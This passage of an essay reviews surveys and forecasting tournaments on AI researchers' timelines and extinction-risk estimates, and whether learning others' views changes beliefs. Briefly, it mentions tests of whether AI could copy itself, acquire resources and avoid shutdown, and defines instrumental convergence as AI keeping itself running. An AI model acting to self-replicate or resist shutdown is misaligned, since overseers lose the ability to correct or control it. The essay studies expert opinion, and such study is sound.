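One rough way to check whether respondents came to agree more is to compare how many years ahead of each survey the combined forecast put a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of HLMI. These points were 9 and 45 years ahead in 2016, 7 and 38 in 2022, and 4 and 24 in 2023. The gap between them shrank from 36 to 20 years, but only because both points came closer. The 50 percent point was five times as far away as the 10 percent point in 2016, and six times as far in 2023. The measure is rough because the combined curve mixes disagreement between respondents with each respondent's own uncertainty. Grace and colleagues publish a sample of individual curves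 for 2022 and 2023, which still range very widely. They warn that the narrower confidence band in 2023 is due to the larger sample.

### What the earlier results could have changed

When people defer to a published average, their answers move closer together but the average stays the same, unless some defer more than others. For example, if five researchers expect HLMI in 2030, 2040, 2060, 2080 and 2090, their average is 2060. If each reads this and moves halfway towards it, their answers become 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2075, which still average 2060. So the 13-year jump probably had a cause other than deference.

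The ESPAI team can show that opinion changed between the two surveys, but not why. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period and anyone impressed by it had a reason to choose an earlier date. But there were also two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, the first moves towards regulation and a great deal of press coverage in the same months, some of it about the 2022 survey itself. The team has no comparison group that saw ChatGPT but missed the headlines, so it can't separate their effects.

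The mean estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. This looks like deference to the published median, but the match is probably a coincidence. When people move towards a median that lies below the mean, the mean falls and the median stays the same. If everyone had moved halfway to the 2022 median of 5 percent, the mean would have fallen to 9.5 percent. But almost every respondent would have had to know the median and give it as much weight as their own judgment, and people who deferred that much about catastrophe would presumably have deferred about dates as well.

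The ESPAI also includes a repeated question about second-order beliefs: how much respondents think they disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. In 2016, more than half said "not much". In 2023, 44 percent said so, while 46 percent said they disagreed a moderate amount and 10 percent a lot. This change would be expected if researchers had learned from the first survey how divided they were, but they could also have learned it from the public arguments that followed ChatGPT.

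### The same people, three years later

A change between rounds of the ESPAI could also occur because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that avoided this problem by contacting all 352 respondents to the first ESPAI. The researchers got 84 replies and could match 49 people to their earlier forecasts.

The combined forecast of these 49 people for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the 14-year shift may be chance. They had more reason than most to look up the results of the 2016 survey, which put HLMI in 2061, because they had helped produce them. Any real shift in their combined forecast was away from that published date. The combined forecast doesn't show whether their individual forecasts drew closer together, which would be a better sign that they were deferring to the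 survey.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group in 2019, who gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060. The 2016 survey's date, recalculated with the same method, was 2058. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet, since it required machines to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The new group also expected AI to do some tasks much sooner. Their date for AI writing a bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey.

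Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecasts for many tasks moved earlier, while their forecasts for human-level AI stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier, while their task forecasts changed little. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's forecasts for tasks and for human-level AI, which suggests that many respondents do not derive one from the other. If their date for human-level AI is mostly an impression, it can change with the mood among researchers, and a published average is only one of many possible influences.

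### Sending the answers back to the experts

Researchers who answer the ESPAI may never look at the results. In the Delphi method, the organisers send every participant an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, before asking again. After a few rounds, the answers have usually moved closer together.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which number was right, so the experiment showed only that the experts' estimates had moved closer together.

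Psychologists have argued ever since about whether such agreement makes answers more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions, such as how many murders the country had recorded in a year. When students could see one another's answers, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's answer did not become more accurate. But Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve comparisons and less accurate in two.

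Both results make sense if the effect depends on who revises their answer. Suppose the true number is 100. Two people who know the subject answer 95 and 105, and three who are guessing answer 150, 200 and 400, so the mean is 190. If only the guessers move halfway to the mean, the answers get closer together and the new mean is 172, which is closer to the truth. If only the two who know the subject move halfway, the answers also get closer together, but the mean rises to 208.

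Delphi therefore works when the people who know most are also the least likely to change their answers. That may be true of murder statistics, where someone who has seen the figure knows she has seen it. But on the risk of extinction from AI, a person can be very unlikely to change their answer without having any such knowledge. In the NLP metasurvey, the respondents who were most confident about their colleagues' opinions were no more accurate than the others.

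### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Participants worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's conclusions.

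*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) concluded that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about an eighth of the AI experts'. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was about 2 percent and the experts' was about 12 percent.

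Ignorance of each other's opinions cannot explain this, because the participants had read one another's arguments and had even tried to predict one another's forecasts. But they also had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, so AI got only part of their attention.

The institute then tried again with AI alone. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 AI-risk experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For about two months they read, discussed and looked for the questions behind their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, which left the worried group's median more than 150 times the sceptics'.

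They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on what participants said they would then believe, learning the answer would close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty.

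Even a good test can do little to narrow a disagreement. In an invented example, a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and would raise it to 28 percent if the testers said yes or lower it to 18 if they said no. A sceptic puts it at 0.12 percent, and would go up to 1 percent on a yes or stay near 0.1 on a no. A no would narrow the gap between them from about 20 points to 18. A yes would widen it to 27 points, even though the sceptic would then think catastrophe about eight times as likely as before.

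The two groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups thought powerful AI could do great harm, and much of their disagreement was about how soon. A question about extinction by 2100 cannot separate that disagreement from one about whether the harm will happen at all.

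Calling the failure to converge irrational requires knowing which side should have moved. There is some recent evidence about this for the pace of AI, where forecasts can be checked against events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had been further off than AI experts, although both groups had expected slower progress than occurred. The experts in the 2022 tournament would probably have done worse if they had deferred to the superforecasters about the speed of progress. This weakens the argument that the experts should have deferred to people with better records on other subjects, though it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction.

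### What keeps the sides apart

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with arguments for AI risk and their reactions to them. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

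Field suggests explaining the basic concepts better. This may help with people who have never heard the arguments, but the sceptics in the two-month study had discussed them at length and barely changed their views. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it. Even so, 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can accept that without knowing the literature or thinking the danger is high.

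Experts can also disagree about AI risk because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its panel gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Two experts who agree on the risk in each scenario can therefore differ by a factor of five in their overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

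More measurements will not necessarily settle disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive. METR (2025) noted considerable disagreement about what tests of AI's ability to do AI research imply, and ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed most. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines for advanced AI differ greatly. An important reason is that they disagree about how much they can infer about its arrival from a high benchmark score. If so, they could agree on every test result without changing their forecasts.

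### A panel that keeps answering

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to showing how individual experts change their minds as results come out. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since the summer of 2025 and publishes their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, with 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in the forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 percent.

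In the first survey, panelists estimated how much AI would have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from the same people:

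| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15 percent ended more than a point higher and 11 percent more than a point lower. One point is the difference between electricity and agriculture on the scale, so people in the 74 percent could still have changed their minds quite a lot.

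The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half in those nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Both groups raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by more. They could have seen each other's forecasts, because the institute published the first results in November 2025. But if they had only been deferring to each other, the experts would have lowered theirs, so both groups were probably reacting to the same progress in AI. The general public had access to the same news but barely changed their forecasts, perhaps because fewer of them followed it.

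Events can settle disagreements that reading other people's forecasts would not. In 2025 the panel's median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof that Live Science reported in September 2026 settled that question, regardless of who deserves the credit. People can't wait for a similar event to settle the question of extinction.

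### People who already worry

In February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The median among published AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent.

People who think the danger is high are more likely to go into AI safety, and the organisers had invited people who work on existential risk. We would therefore expect the higher number even if working on the subject never changed anyone's mind. The questions also differed, and AI advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026. A few respondents wrote that they would not count a loss of human control as disempowerment if human values still shaped the future.

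These 59 people agreed fairly well about dates, and half of them named a year between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AGI. They disagreed much more about the risk, with estimates from 5 to 95 percent and the middle half between 14 and 50. Many of them read the same essays and meet at the same events, so they must know one another's opinions better than most ESPAI respondents do. Knowing colleagues' opinions evidently does not bring agreement about the risk, even in a group selected for concern about it.

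A small study at Harvard measured how a single evening of argument affected people's views on existential risk from AI. In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a short talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers, before and after the event, to a question from the ESPAI with the added assumption that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

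The audience was already very worried. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent before the event and between 60 and 80 percent after it, although 61 percent of people did not change their answer. How much people moved depended on how much they had heard about the subject before:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
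| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is weak evidence about AI researchers. The audience had chosen to come to an event about a book with that title, and no comparison group heard a different talk. They answered the same question twice within about an hour, so some may have felt they were supposed to change their answer. One of the two authors was the speaker. Still, the result fits the pattern in the other studies, where arguments changed the views of people who had not heard them before but hardly affected those who had.

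The event also created a disagreement between newcomers and experts, who had given similar answers beforehand. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher answers than the experts. Since ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the risks gave a median of 5 percent, many AI researchers may still be newcomers in this sense. However, Kestin and Soares gave their audience arguments, while people who read the ESPAI's results get only numbers.

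### Telling people what others think

The evidence so far suggests that learning other people's estimates of the danger has little effect on a person's own estimate. Experiments on other topics suggest that this kind of information can have a much larger effect on people's beliefs about what others think, and sometimes on what people do.

The best-known example is *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), which recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes, but on average the men expected only 63 percent of the others in the room to say so. The researchers then told a random half of them the true figure. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a service that helps women find jobs. Of the men who were told the figure,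 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group. The difference in how many had such a job was too small to rule out chance.

Most of these men already approved of women working and only needed to know that their neighbours did too. They did not need common knowledge, because each could sign up without waiting for anyone else. Ruth is in a similar position if she only wants to bring up AI risk at lunch, but not if she wants colleagues to refuse a project with her.

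In the experiment, the gap between what the men believed about one another and the truth was 24 percentage points. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, the corresponding gap on AI catastrophe was one point. Telling those researchers the true share could not have changed the average belief much, although it could have helped individuals who had guessed far too low. The gap on the power of scaling was 30 points, so publishing that result could have corrected much more. Michael and colleagues did not later check whether it did.

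Telling people that climate scientists agree changes their second-order beliefs (what they think scientists believe) more than their first-order beliefs (what they themselves believe about the climate). In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised their own belief in climate change by 0.10 at most, and had no direct effect on their support for public action. The average person who got the message estimated scientific agreement higher than about 68 percent of those who did not, but believed in climate change more strongly than only about 54 percent of them.

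A message about AI researchers' views would probably affect first-order beliefs even less. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously, so a person who trusts them knows what to believe, but the ESPAI's respondents disagree with one another, and their median of 5 percent will alarm some readers and reassure others.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to random groups among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence against Tim van Erven's complaint that talk of extinction hides those harms. However, the headlines were not survey results, and the readers were members of the public, whose opinions were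 less settled to begin with than those of people who build AI.

The experiment most relevant to Ruth's problem is also about the climate. *Climate of Silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found that students who were concerned about climate change, but wrongly thought that others weren't, were less willing to discuss it and expected to seem less competent if they did. When the researchers led students to believe that others shared their opinion, the students became more willing to talk. This is close to what Grace hopes a survey can do for AI. However, the students only said what they would do in a discussion, and people do not always speak up when they say they will. Students also risk much less by misjudging their classmates than an employee does by misjudging her company.

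In the 2023 ESPAI, 671 respondents said to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent", slightly fewer than the year before. The question was not about other researchers' concerns, and many respondents may have been thinking of films and newspapers. But a worried researcher who reads that more than half of her colleagues attribute such concerns largely to misunderstanding may decide to keep hers to herself.
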